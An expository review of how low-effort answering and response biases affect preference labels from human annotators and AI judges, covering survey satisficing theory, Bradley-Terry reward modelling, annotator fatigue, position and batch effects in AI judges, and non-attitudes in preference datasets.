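# Low-effort answering and response biases in human preference annotators and AI judges

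## How preference labels are collected, and how people answer with little effort

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an evaluator judged better. Companies that build language models collect many of these labels to train models and to compare finished ones. The evaluator may be an annotator (a person paid to give labels or ratings) or an AI judge (a language model that a developer prompts to compare the responses). The labels matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model learns what counts as a good response only from preference labels.

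Developers rely on judgments because a program cannot check many of the qualities they want from a model, such as whether a story is engaging. Someone has to decide which of two responses is better, then do the same for the next pair. Survey researchers have spent decades studying what people do when a question requires more thought than they care to give. They call this behavior satisficing, which means giving an answer that seems good enough instead of doing the mental work to find the best one. Some satisficing produces response bias, a systematic tendency to answer in a way that does not depend on what the question should measure.

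### One label, from prompt to reward model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its procedure in enough detail to trace a single label through it. The dataset, which the chip company NVIDIA released, contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

The team took each prompt from one of two public collections of real chatbot conversations and had two different models from a pool of 17 each write a response. Three to five annotators then independently scored the pair from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero, and each wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. They could also choose a separate option if neither response was valid.

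The team then removed any comparison that received even one "neither is valid" vote. For each remaining comparison, they kept the three scores closest to each other. If those three were more than two points apart, they discarded the comparison; otherwise, they recorded the rounded average. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. The team keeps the first three, which average −1.67, and the dataset records −2, with no sign that two of the five annotators preferred the other response.

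The dataset has a weighted Cohen's kappa (a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of 0.89, which is very high. But Wang and colleagues credit part of it to the removal of outlying scores and disputed comparisons. The figure therefore describes agreement on the labels that were kept, and is a poor guide to how often annotators agree when they first answer.

Next the label goes into a reward model. Most developers discard the strength of the preference and keep only a winner and a loser, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. They then assume the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$:

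$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the gap counts; adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising for each pair

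$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model already scores the better response 1 point above the other. The loss is 0.31 if the label agrees with that ranking and 1.31 if it disagrees. The push on the scores is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the observed label. The formula does not adjust for how carefully the annotator answered, so a careless mistake pushes the scores about 2.7 times as hard as a correct label.

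The Bradley-Terry model does not explain why people prefer one response to another. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation and recommends it for its simple loss. It notes that the score represents whatever aspects of a response the evaluator actually used. For example, if annotators judged responses partly by the number of headings, the score partly measures the number of headings.

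An AI judge receives much the same material as an annotator, but as text. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. It contains instructions to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let the order or length of the answers or the assistants' names influence the decision. The user's question and the two answers follow. The model returns a short explanation and then A, B, or C for a tie. A script can turn that letter into a preference label, which is then used in the same calculations as a human label. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI label costs under a cent.

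### The four stages of an answer

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an attitude question into four stages, which survey researchers now usually call comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. The respondent works out what the question is about, recalls relevant facts and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and fits that judgment to one of the available answers.

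Each stage can go wrong by itself. In one experiment, Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% favoured it. After a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% did, apparently because respondents now took it for a measure against inflation, which is a failure of comprehension. Retrieval can go wrong because people recall only something like a sample of what they know, in which whatever comes to mind most easily is over-represented. Tourangeau and Rasinski expected the whole process to be superficial when interest is low and time is short, conditions that fit piecework labelling fairly well.

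The theory of satisficing explains when people cut the process short. The economist Herbert Simon had used the word for settling on a satisfactory solution instead of searching for the best one. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) applied it to surveys in *Satisficing*, arguing that interviews demand a lot of mental work for little apparent reward. Krosnick (1991) set out the full theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* and distinguished a weak form of satisficing from a strong one.

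In weak satisficing the respondent goes through all four stages, but carelessly. The shortcuts to expect are choosing the first option that seems acceptable, which shows up as an effect of the order of the options, and acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the content. In strong satisficing the respondent skips retrieval and integration and looks for an answer that will pass. That may mean:

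- endorsing the status quo when a question asks about change
- giving every item the same rating (non-differentiation)
- answering "don't know" to avoid thinking
- picking at random, or "mental coin-flipping"

Three conditions make all of this more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Krosnick thought that they multiply:

$$p(\text{satisficing})=\frac{a_1\,(\text{task difficulty})}{a_2\,(\text{ability})\times a_3\,(\text{motivation})}$$

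The $a$ terms are weights. The ratio can exceed one, so it isn't a literal probability. The multiplication matters because halving motivation doubles satisficing, so the absolute increase is largest where the task was already hard.

Some labelling jobs seem to fit these conditions closely. In a human evaluation for *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace earned one cent per comparison for deciding which of two answers better fitted a "preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071) over helpfulness and verbosity. As precautions, the researchers admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and took the majority of three verdicts. The workers may have been conscientious, but the question was difficult and the pay gave them very little reason to answer it carefully.

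### One pair of responses, with each stage skimped

For example, an annotator might compare two responses to the prompt "In two sentences, explain why the Berlin Wall opened on the night of 9 November 1989." Response 1 explains in two sentences that an East German official, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told a press conference that new travel rules applied at once, and that border guards facing large crowds without clear orders opened the gates. Response 2 has five paragraphs under bold headings and confidently but falsely states that Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the border open that afternoon. An annotator who evaluates both responses carefully should score this pair −2 or −3.

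An annotator who reads the prompt carelessly may miss the words "in two sentences" and answer the easier question of which response is the better essay about the Wall. Response 2 then has the advantage. Written guidelines may not prevent this. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) report in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that survey respondents tend not to read instructions, especially when they believe they already understand the concept.

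An annotator who skimps on retrieval neither recalls the history nor looks it up, and so accepts the claim about Gorbachev, judging only by the headings, tone and amount of detail on the screen. Alternatively, the annotator reads Response 1, finds nothing wrong with it and selects it without finishing Response 2. Taking the first acceptable option happens to yield the right label here. If the responses were in the other order, the same habit would have selected the false essay, so a correct label is weak evidence that the annotator worked carefully.

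At the integration stage, the annotator has noticed that Response 2 ignores the limit, has doubts about Gorbachev, and finds the longer answer richer. Weighing these points against each other is tiresome, so the annotator decides based on the most striking one. If the screen had shown a suggested verdict, the annotator could also have avoided the weighing by agreeing with it.

Low effort can do less damage when annotators map their judgment to an answer option. An annotator who has concluded that Response 1 is much better may still click "slightly better", as they did for the previous twenty pairs. The label then has the right winner but the wrong strength, which matters only if somebody uses the strength, as HelpSteer3-Preference does in its averaging.

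An annotator who satisfices in the strong sense reads neither response and clicks at random or always clicks the same button. They may also be tempted to choose "neither is valid". If a single such vote discards the comparison, everyone else's work on it is lost too.

### How well the predictions have held up

Krosnick and Alwin's evidence was mixed. They used the 1980 General Social Survey, a national interview survey in the United States. About a third of its 1,468 respondents rated the importance of thirteen qualities of a child, such as honesty and good manners, on a five-point scale. Almost 10% gave all thirteen the same rating, and another 10.9% gave all but one or two the same. People with more education varied their ratings more (a correlation of 0.25), as the theory predicts for people with more ability. But parents varied their ratings no more than people without children, although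 the topic presumably mattered more to them.

Some people may sincerely think all thirteen qualities extremely important, and Krosnick and Alwin accepted that uniform ratings partly reflect real opinion. But as they removed the respondents who differentiated least between the qualities, the correlation between valuing self-direction in a child and valuing conformity strengthened from −0.12 in the full sample to as much as −0.47. That was much nearer to what earlier studies had found by making people rank the qualities. Some of this change may be arithmetic, since people whose ratings all move together pull every correlation upwards. Still, a minority of low-effort answers seems to have been enough to hide a relationship.

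The best overview of later research is *Satisficing in Surveys*, in which Roberts and colleagues (2019) coded 141 journal articles from 1987 to 2015. Of the 78 articles that examined task difficulty, 58 reported a significant main effect on response quality, as did 39 of 57 for motivation and 39 of 64 for ability. There was less support for the idea that these three factors multiply. Of the 64 articles that examined more than one factor, and so could have tested for an interaction, 32 reported one.

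The results also depend heavily on which shortcut one looks at.

| Shortcut | Articles examining it | Effects in the predicted direction | Effects in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" answers | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Non-differentiation | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |

The support is respectable for order effects and "don't know" answers, but the results for acquiescence and non-differentiation are split almost evenly. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people and cultures differ in how readily they agree, for reasons unrelated to effort.

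Even the better rows need some discounting, because journals favour positive findings and some of the articles never set out to test the theory. Very few of the studies measured effort. Instead, they inferred satisficing from results such as an order effect. When the expected effect did not appear, researchers usually concluded that nobody was satisficing in that survey, rather than that the theory was wrong. Roberts and colleagues found "little appetite for formal attempts to test or falsify the theory". The safest reading is that hard questions and unmotivated respondents go with worse answers, but the claim that saving effort causes any particular bias needs its own evidence.

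### How far labelling resembles a survey

All of this comes from questionnaires, so its relevance to preference labels depends on how similar the two tasks are. Eckman and colleagues argue that they are similar enough for the findings to apply to labelling. A labelling screen looks like a web survey, with a prompt and a closed set of answers. Both can ask about facts or opinions, and both need answers that reflect participants' actual judgments, from a group varied enough to represent the relevant population.

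They also list differences between surveys and labelling tasks. Survey respondents answer many different questions and stop when the questions run out, whereas annotators answer nearly the same question repeatedly and often go on until they choose to stop. Respondents are mostly asked about themselves, and annotators mostly about something external. Pollsters want to estimate a proportion in a population, while developers want patterns from which a model can predict labels for unseen pairs.

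The question "Which response is better?" is about a text, but it often calls for the annotator's own opinion. Retrieval also differs from retrieval in a survey, because much of the relevant information is on the screen or a web search away rather than in memory. An annotator who saves effort is therefore more likely to skip reading or checking something than to fail to recall it. Repetition probably makes satisficing more tempting in labelling than in surveys, though an annotator, unlike most survey respondents, may have an employer who checks the work.

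There is some direct evidence that question layout affects annotators as it affects survey respondents. Eckman and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Kern and others in which annotators marked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Some answered both questions on one screen and others on separate screens. Separate screens produced more labels of both kinds, and models trained on those labels performed better on several metrics. Although the task was classification rather than a comparison of two responses, layout had the effect that survey research on select-all-that-apply questions would predict.

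### Noise, bias and taste

An annotator might pick the longer response accidentally, out of a habit of treating length as a sign of quality without reading closely, or because they sincerely prefer fuller answers. The label is the same in all three cases, but its effect on a reward model differs.

Noise is error that doesn't systematically favor either response. If the better response has a Bradley-Terry score 1 higher than the other, a careful annotator prefers it 73% of the time. If the annotator hits the wrong button at random in a fifth of cases, that figure falls to 64%. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to those labels gives a gap of about 0.57, which is too small but still puts the better response ahead. More labels will make that ordering clearer.

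Bias shifts labels in a particular direction. Suppose the shorter of two responses deserves a lead of 1 in log-odds, but annotators unwittingly credit the longer one with 1.5 for its length. The longer response then wins 62% of the time, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of this wrong preference more precise.

The same equation describes both legitimate taste and bias. If readers really do get 1.5 worth of value from the extra detail, then the longer response is better for them and 62% is the correct answer. Collecting more labels can't distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same labels. Distinguishing them requires checking whether the preference persists when the extra length is padding, or when the annotator has time to read properly. Whether a preference counts as bias also depends on what the label should measure. If the guidelines call for brevity, even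 a sincere liking for length is an error. The MT-Bench prompt is muddled on this point because it instructs the judge to consider level of detail and also to disregard length.

Disagreement between annotators is just as ambiguous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions, in a culture and often in a hurry, and notes that two reasonable people may differ. Wang and colleagues dropped comparisons with widely spread scores, reasoning that either the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something important. Their rule therefore discards differences in taste along with carelessness.

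Human labels seem more biased than Lambert's rule of thumb suggests, which is that human labels are high-noise and low-bias while AI labels are the reverse. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place labels on a spectrum from answers with no opinion behind them to genuine preferences. In two RLHF datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some close verdicts would flip even if the inconsistency were pure noise, because filtering leaves fewer voters, but such a large shift in the averages is harder to explain by noise.

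### The same pattern without the effort

Satisficing theory assumes that thinking takes effort and that respondents get tired, get bored and want to finish. AI judges, like people, can favour a response because of its position, but these pressures don't give a language model a reason to examine the second response less closely than the first.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) traces position bias to two parts of the model's architecture. One is causal attention, the rule that each word can draw only on words before it. When a model compares two responses, it can therefore use the first while processing the second, but not the reverse. The other is position embeddings, the signals that tell the network where each word stands. The rest of the network gives the same result wherever a passage appears. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that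 training data also matter. In its experiments, small two-layer networks with causal attention and no position signals learned a bias towards the beginning when the training data had one, but could not learn a bias towards the end.

A model could also pick up human shortcuts from the human text and labels it was trained on, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises an earlier test of nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions, in which the models generally did not reproduce human response biases. In the benchmark's own results, current models lean strongly towards "yes" or "no", but the direction varies from model to model.

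This difference in cause affects which remedies work. If an annotator takes the first acceptable response to save effort, then better pay, shorter sessions or an easier question should help. Shorter sessions won't help an AI judge that handles each comparison as a fresh prompt, because it doesn't tire, and a bonus won't change how its attention works. When an AI judge does use less effort, it is because the developer set it up that way. Early set-ups had the model answer at once and checked whether "A" or "B" was the more probable next word, while most now have it write some reasoning before its verdict.

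## Effort, fatigue and repetition

Survey respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer, and an annotator may answer the same question hundreds of times. Some respondents start speeding, answering faster than they could have read the question. Some straightline, choosing the option in the same position every time. Others learn that a "yes" brings up further questions and begin to answer "no", which survey researchers call motivated misreporting.

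Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, notes that annotation research has barely explored speeding and straightlining. There is some evidence of misreporting. In one of Beck's experiments, annotators checked labels they believed an AI had suggested, and they were less likely to correct a label if they had to supply the right value as well as flag the error. Similarly, if a preference form required an explanation only for "much better", annotators could avoid the extra work by choosing "slightly better".

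### How labels change over a session

In a 2024 experiment by Beck and colleagues, annotators judged whether tweets were hateful or offensive. The more tweets an annotator had already labelled, the less likely they were to flag the next one. The decline was statistically significant, but Beck describes it as small.

As Eckman and colleagues point out, the design could not show what caused the decline. Bored annotators might stop looking for offence and leave tweets unflagged. A very hateful tweet might make the ones after it seem mild, and an earlier study by the same group found preliminary signs of this. Annotators might also have flagged too much at first and then improved. Each of these would produce the same decline. To tell them apart, researchers would need expert labels to check whether later answers were better or worse, and would need to randomly vary how hateful the preceding tweets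 were. Few researchers have followed this up. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why annotators disagree about offensive language, still does not account for item order or batch effects.

A longer labelling project shows a much larger change, though with only three annotators. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between the students, again measured by a form of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 near the end, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the students were working on autopilot.

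The run lengths are weaker evidence than they look. Randomly shuffling labels in the proportions of the finished dataset would produce an average run of about 1.6. The late runs are only slightly longer than that, and the early ones are slightly shorter.

Speed was a poor guide to quality. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after the pace had levelled off. Annotators often get faster because they have learned the task. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), this early learning phase lasted about 25 tweets.

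The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that coursework deadlines broke up the later sessions. The long gaps were in the later batches, so the effects of scheduling and fatigue are hard to separate. Agreement as high as 0.98 also raises the possibility that students working at the same time sometimes discussed the tweets, although the procedure called for independent labels.

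### The influence of the previous item

An annotator can work carefully and still judge an item against the one before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for this by predicting each label from the same worker's previous label and from a reference answer:

$$Y_{i,t}=\beta_0+\beta_1Y_{i,t-1}+\beta_2\,\text{Gold}+\eta$$

Here $Y_{i,t}$ is worker $i$'s answer to item $t$, Gold is the reference answer and $\eta$ is random error. If workers judge each item separately, $\beta_1$ should be zero. A negative value means workers tend to move away from their last answer, and a positive value means they stay close to it.

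The results went in both directions. When workers decided which of two events happened first, $\beta_1$ was −0.57 among those who were at least 60% accurate. The coefficient is in log-odds because the task had only two possible answers. It means that workers who had just given one answer had about 43% lower odds of giving that answer next than workers who had just given the other. This may reflect the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that after several answers of one kind the other is due, or contrast between successive items.

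Translation ratings on a 100-point slider showed the opposite pattern. The coefficient was 0.03 for good workers and 0.19 for workers who failed the quality checks. A translation that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than one that followed a poorly rated one. Averaging the ratings of fifteen workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because all of them saw the translations in the same order. Giving each worker a separate random order would turn this shared bias into noise that averaging can reduce.

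For good workers, the effect of the previous translation shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item session to 0.015 in the last third, although fatigue should have made it grow. Mathur and colleagues think these workers were still learning how to use the scale. Workers who failed the quality checks showed no such improvement.

All of these tasks ask for a classification or rating of a single item. Comparing two responses should give some protection against contrast effects. A very bad previous pair may make both of the next responses look better, but if it raises both by the same amount, the gap between their Bradley-Terry scores stays the same. Comparison does not protect a "neither is valid" vote, which depends on how good the responses seem in absolute terms. It also does not prevent the gambler's fallacy, because an annotator who has picked the left-hand response four times in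 a row may feel that the right-hand one is due.

### Fatigue in preference labelling

There is much less direct evidence about preference labels. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when annotators made a plain choice between two responses, by 0.06 with a five-point scale, and by 0.03 with the answer format the paper proposes. Each format had only five annotators, so one or two conscientious people could account for the difference. The decline is plausible, but its size is unknown.

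Timing can show whether someone gives up partway through. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven people each compare 60 pairs of stories and tracked how long they spent on each pair, in order. Each story was about 450 words long, and annotators rated every pair on six qualities. The annotators' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Reading 900 words in 108 seconds means reading 500 words a minute, with no time left for the ratings. The researchers kept the data of one very fast annotator, a professional reader whose pace stayed steady throughout. A steady pace makes a late drop in effort unlikely, but someone who skims every pair also has a steady pace.

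Some projects filter out careless work before training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) removed 151 of 972 preference judgments (16%) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. That total includes problems other than low effort, and it doesn't show whether the bad judgments came late in a session.

Preference datasets often lack the data needed to measure the effects of fatigue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that these datasets contain the prompt, the responses and the label, often with a timestamp, but usually not the annotator's time on task, breaks or workload. They hypothesize that stressful conditions could push many annotators' preferences in the same direction, so that averaging would not remove the error, but they have not measured this effect.

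Employers can also pressure annotators into speeding. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on their survey of 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers with complaints may have been more willing to take part. Still, a fast label may come from an annotator who wanted more time to read.

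### Handing the work to a chatbot

The easiest way to avoid reading two long responses is now to ask a chatbot which is better. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their work for similar uses of AI. One contractor said that people were "let go for it all the time". Mercor, a company that employs some of these contractors, said it bans language models on its projects and immediately removes anyone it catches using them. These accounts show that the practice exists and that employers take it seriously, but they don't show how often it happens.

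Another rater, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Deliberately picking the worst does more harm, because a reversed label reduces the better response's winning margin by twice as much as a random one. If careful annotators prefer the better response 73% of the time, making a tenth of the labels random lowers that figure to 70.7%, while reversing a tenth lowers it to 68.4%.

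More systematic evidence comes from tasks in which people write text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had used crowdworkers to collect free-text answers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model, but this is not an estimate of how many workers use one. For that, the paper cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted to doing so for open-ended questions. The 2023 figure is out of date, since both chatbots and people's habits have changed a great deal.

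Annotators could use AI more or less often for preference labelling than for writing tasks. Choosing between two responses takes less work than writing a paragraph, so annotators have less to gain by delegating it. But reading two long responses is tedious, and AI use is harder to detect without a written answer. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, the most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each cited by 64%. When annotators submit only a preference label, reviewers can check completion time but not writing style. Asking for a written justification lets them check both, but it also gives annotators another reason to use a chatbot.

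When an annotator delegates a label to a chatbot, the developer pays human rates for an AI judge's label, and the chatbot's biases enter a dataset that the developer believes to be human-labeled. If many annotators consult the same chatbot, their agreement will look like independent confirmation even though it isn't.

### What resembles fatigue in an AI judge

*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) proposes that language models do something like satisficing when they rely on frequent patterns instead of working through a prompt. Li asked three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 to classify the main contribution of each of 816 biomedical papers from its abstract. Rearranging the options or reversing the question changed between 5% and 25% of the labels, and the larger models were more stable.

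Fatigue can't explain this, because each answer was a single token (a word or fragment of a word). Li's results fit satisficing theory in one respect, which is that the theory predicts more shortcuts from less able respondents, but almost any account of judgment predicts that weaker models will be less reliable. Supporting the analogy would require a more distinctive result, such as judgments that get worse as the workload grows.

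For an AI judge, the closest thing to a long session is a prompt with many items. Developers batch items this way to save money, because the model then processes the instructions only once per batch. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, then grade the same items again in new random batches. On judging harmful comments and grading short student answers, 11–22% of decisions changed. Trivial changes, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, had much smaller effects. One model marked a student's answer correct when grading it alone, partly correct in two random batches and correct in a third, with high confidence every time.

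Accuracy statistics hid nearly all of this, because some items moved up while others moved down. Xie and Alanwar also show why a small influence on the judge's underlying scores can change many verdicts. Let $D$ be the share of the variance in those scores that comes from the change of batch. If the cut-off between the two verdicts lies at the median score, then

$$P(\text{verdict changes})=\frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}\approx\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

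The approximation holds when $D$ is small. A share of 1% changes 4.5% of verdicts, and a share of 10% changes 14.4%.

Xie and Alanwar kept some items in place in a batch of 25 and shuffled the items around them. In the first position, 4.0% of decisions changed, compared with between 9.9% and 11.8% at the four later positions they tested, including the last. Verdicts became less stable once the model had written an earlier one, but instability hardly grew after that, whereas something like fatigue should make it grow steadily towards the end of the batch. Replacing either the model's earlier verdicts or the neighbouring texts changed later decisions, so the better human parallel is judging an item against its predecessors, as Mathur's workers did.

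Task difficulty and model ability did affect how often decisions changed. Only 2.9–3.9% changed on an easy task, sorting reviews by star rating, and models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed fewer decisions on the harder tasks than smaller models did. The models judged single items, so these percentages may not hold for batches of response pairs.

Developers also save money by asking an AI judge to check several criteria in one call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that this lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller of two judges more likely to say that a response met a criterion. An overloaded human checker might well do the same. The practical damage was limited, however, and the stronger judge was less affected.

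Long inputs are a different kind of burden. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models could judge whether research reports and records of coding sessions met specific requirements. The coding records were about seven times as long as the reports. Each score below is the average of a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing would score 50.

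| Evaluator | Research reports, about 7,100 tokens | Coding records, about 49,400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |

Human annotators also did worse on the coding records, so part of the drop probably reflects harder material. The comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because the two tasks also differ in subject and in what the judge has to check. The drop varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 lost 2 points, fewer than the human annotators, while the two Qwen models lost about 16 each.

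An AI judge's nearest equivalent to effort is the number of reasoning tokens it generates before answering. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges do better when they reason explicitly, but more detailed evidence on how much reasoning helps comes from question answering. In *ReasonLab* (2026), turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. Raising the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens then added at most 2.1 points for any of the four model families tested. The models had used only 7–20% of a medium budget, so the budget can't have been what limited their accuracy.

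Forcing a model to keep reasoning can even make its answers worse. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), researchers made models reason past the point where they would have stopped. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, the extra reasoning changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this happened sooner on easier problems. This weakens the analogy with satisficing, where the problem is always too little thought. If judging works the same way, a developer can make an AI judge worse by demanding more effort on an easy comparison.

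## Answers given without a settled preference

An annotator can read two responses carefully and still have no clear view of which is better. They have to choose anyway, and the dataset records that choice in the same way as a firm preference. Better pay or shorter sessions may not help, because there may be no preference to report.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Political scientists have found that people often change their answers when asked the same question twice. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe interviews in which the same Americans were asked about relations with Russia and government services in January 1980 and again in June. Even with the answers grouped into four broad categories, only 45–55% of people gave the same answer both times, and about 30% could have done so by chance.

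The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that much of the instability in survey answers comes from non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion and politely pick an option almost at random. Critics replied that people do have stable attitudes, but that vague questions measure them badly.

Zaller and Feldman reject both explanations. They think most people hold conflicting considerations and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind at that moment. Recent thoughts are more likely to come to mind. In May, one of their respondents, a teacher, wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher had real reasons both times, so it is unlikely that the teacher had no opinion.

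Interviewers looked for such conflicts by asking some people, before they answered, to say what came to mind. About three quarters of them showed some ambivalence on each of three issues. That figure depends on how the interview notes were read by coders, who disagreed on 10–15% of cases.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient. Ghafouri and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Paul Slovic, and cite experiments in which people chose one option over another but rated the rejected option higher when they scored both. An annotator comparing a warm response with a precise one might therefore choose differently on different days. Each label would still carry some information about what the annotator values, whereas a non-attitude carries none.

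### Conflicting ratings in two datasets

In most preference datasets, annotators never see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two datasets that contain repeated or similar items. In PRISM, people rate chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. Both datasets contain ratings on scales of about 100 points, not choices between two responses.

The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, about one standard deviation of the changes in an annotator's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

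Both rates probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response to the same prompt, and a different response may deserve a different score. In PluriHarms, some paired prompts differed in how harmful they were. The counts in the paper's appendix imply that in 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also thought more harmful. Leaving out those cases lowers the rate to about 20%.

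Ghafouri and colleagues also report two higher inconsistency rates for PRISM, which they do not reconcile with the 19.9%. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, and an appendix gives an overall rate of 54.9% from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. If the larger pool includes different responses to the same prompt, many of its score differences could be reasonable.

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where a person rated the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once and gave scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories.

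| Category | Cases | Why they chose it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Nothing in the content to have a preference about | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | Several reasonable ways to judge the response | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | Signs of confusion or of not reading | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
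| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A real view that was not yet firm | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also sorted the cases themselves, based on the type of content. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they believed nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

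Another possible explanation for the "Hello" example is that the annotator thought the greeting was fine every time but didn't know what score a fine greeting deserves. It could get 50 for being unremarkable or 100 for having nothing wrong with it, although the 10 is harder to explain. Comparing two responses would avoid this problem, but if both were ordinary greetings, the annotator would have almost no basis for choosing.

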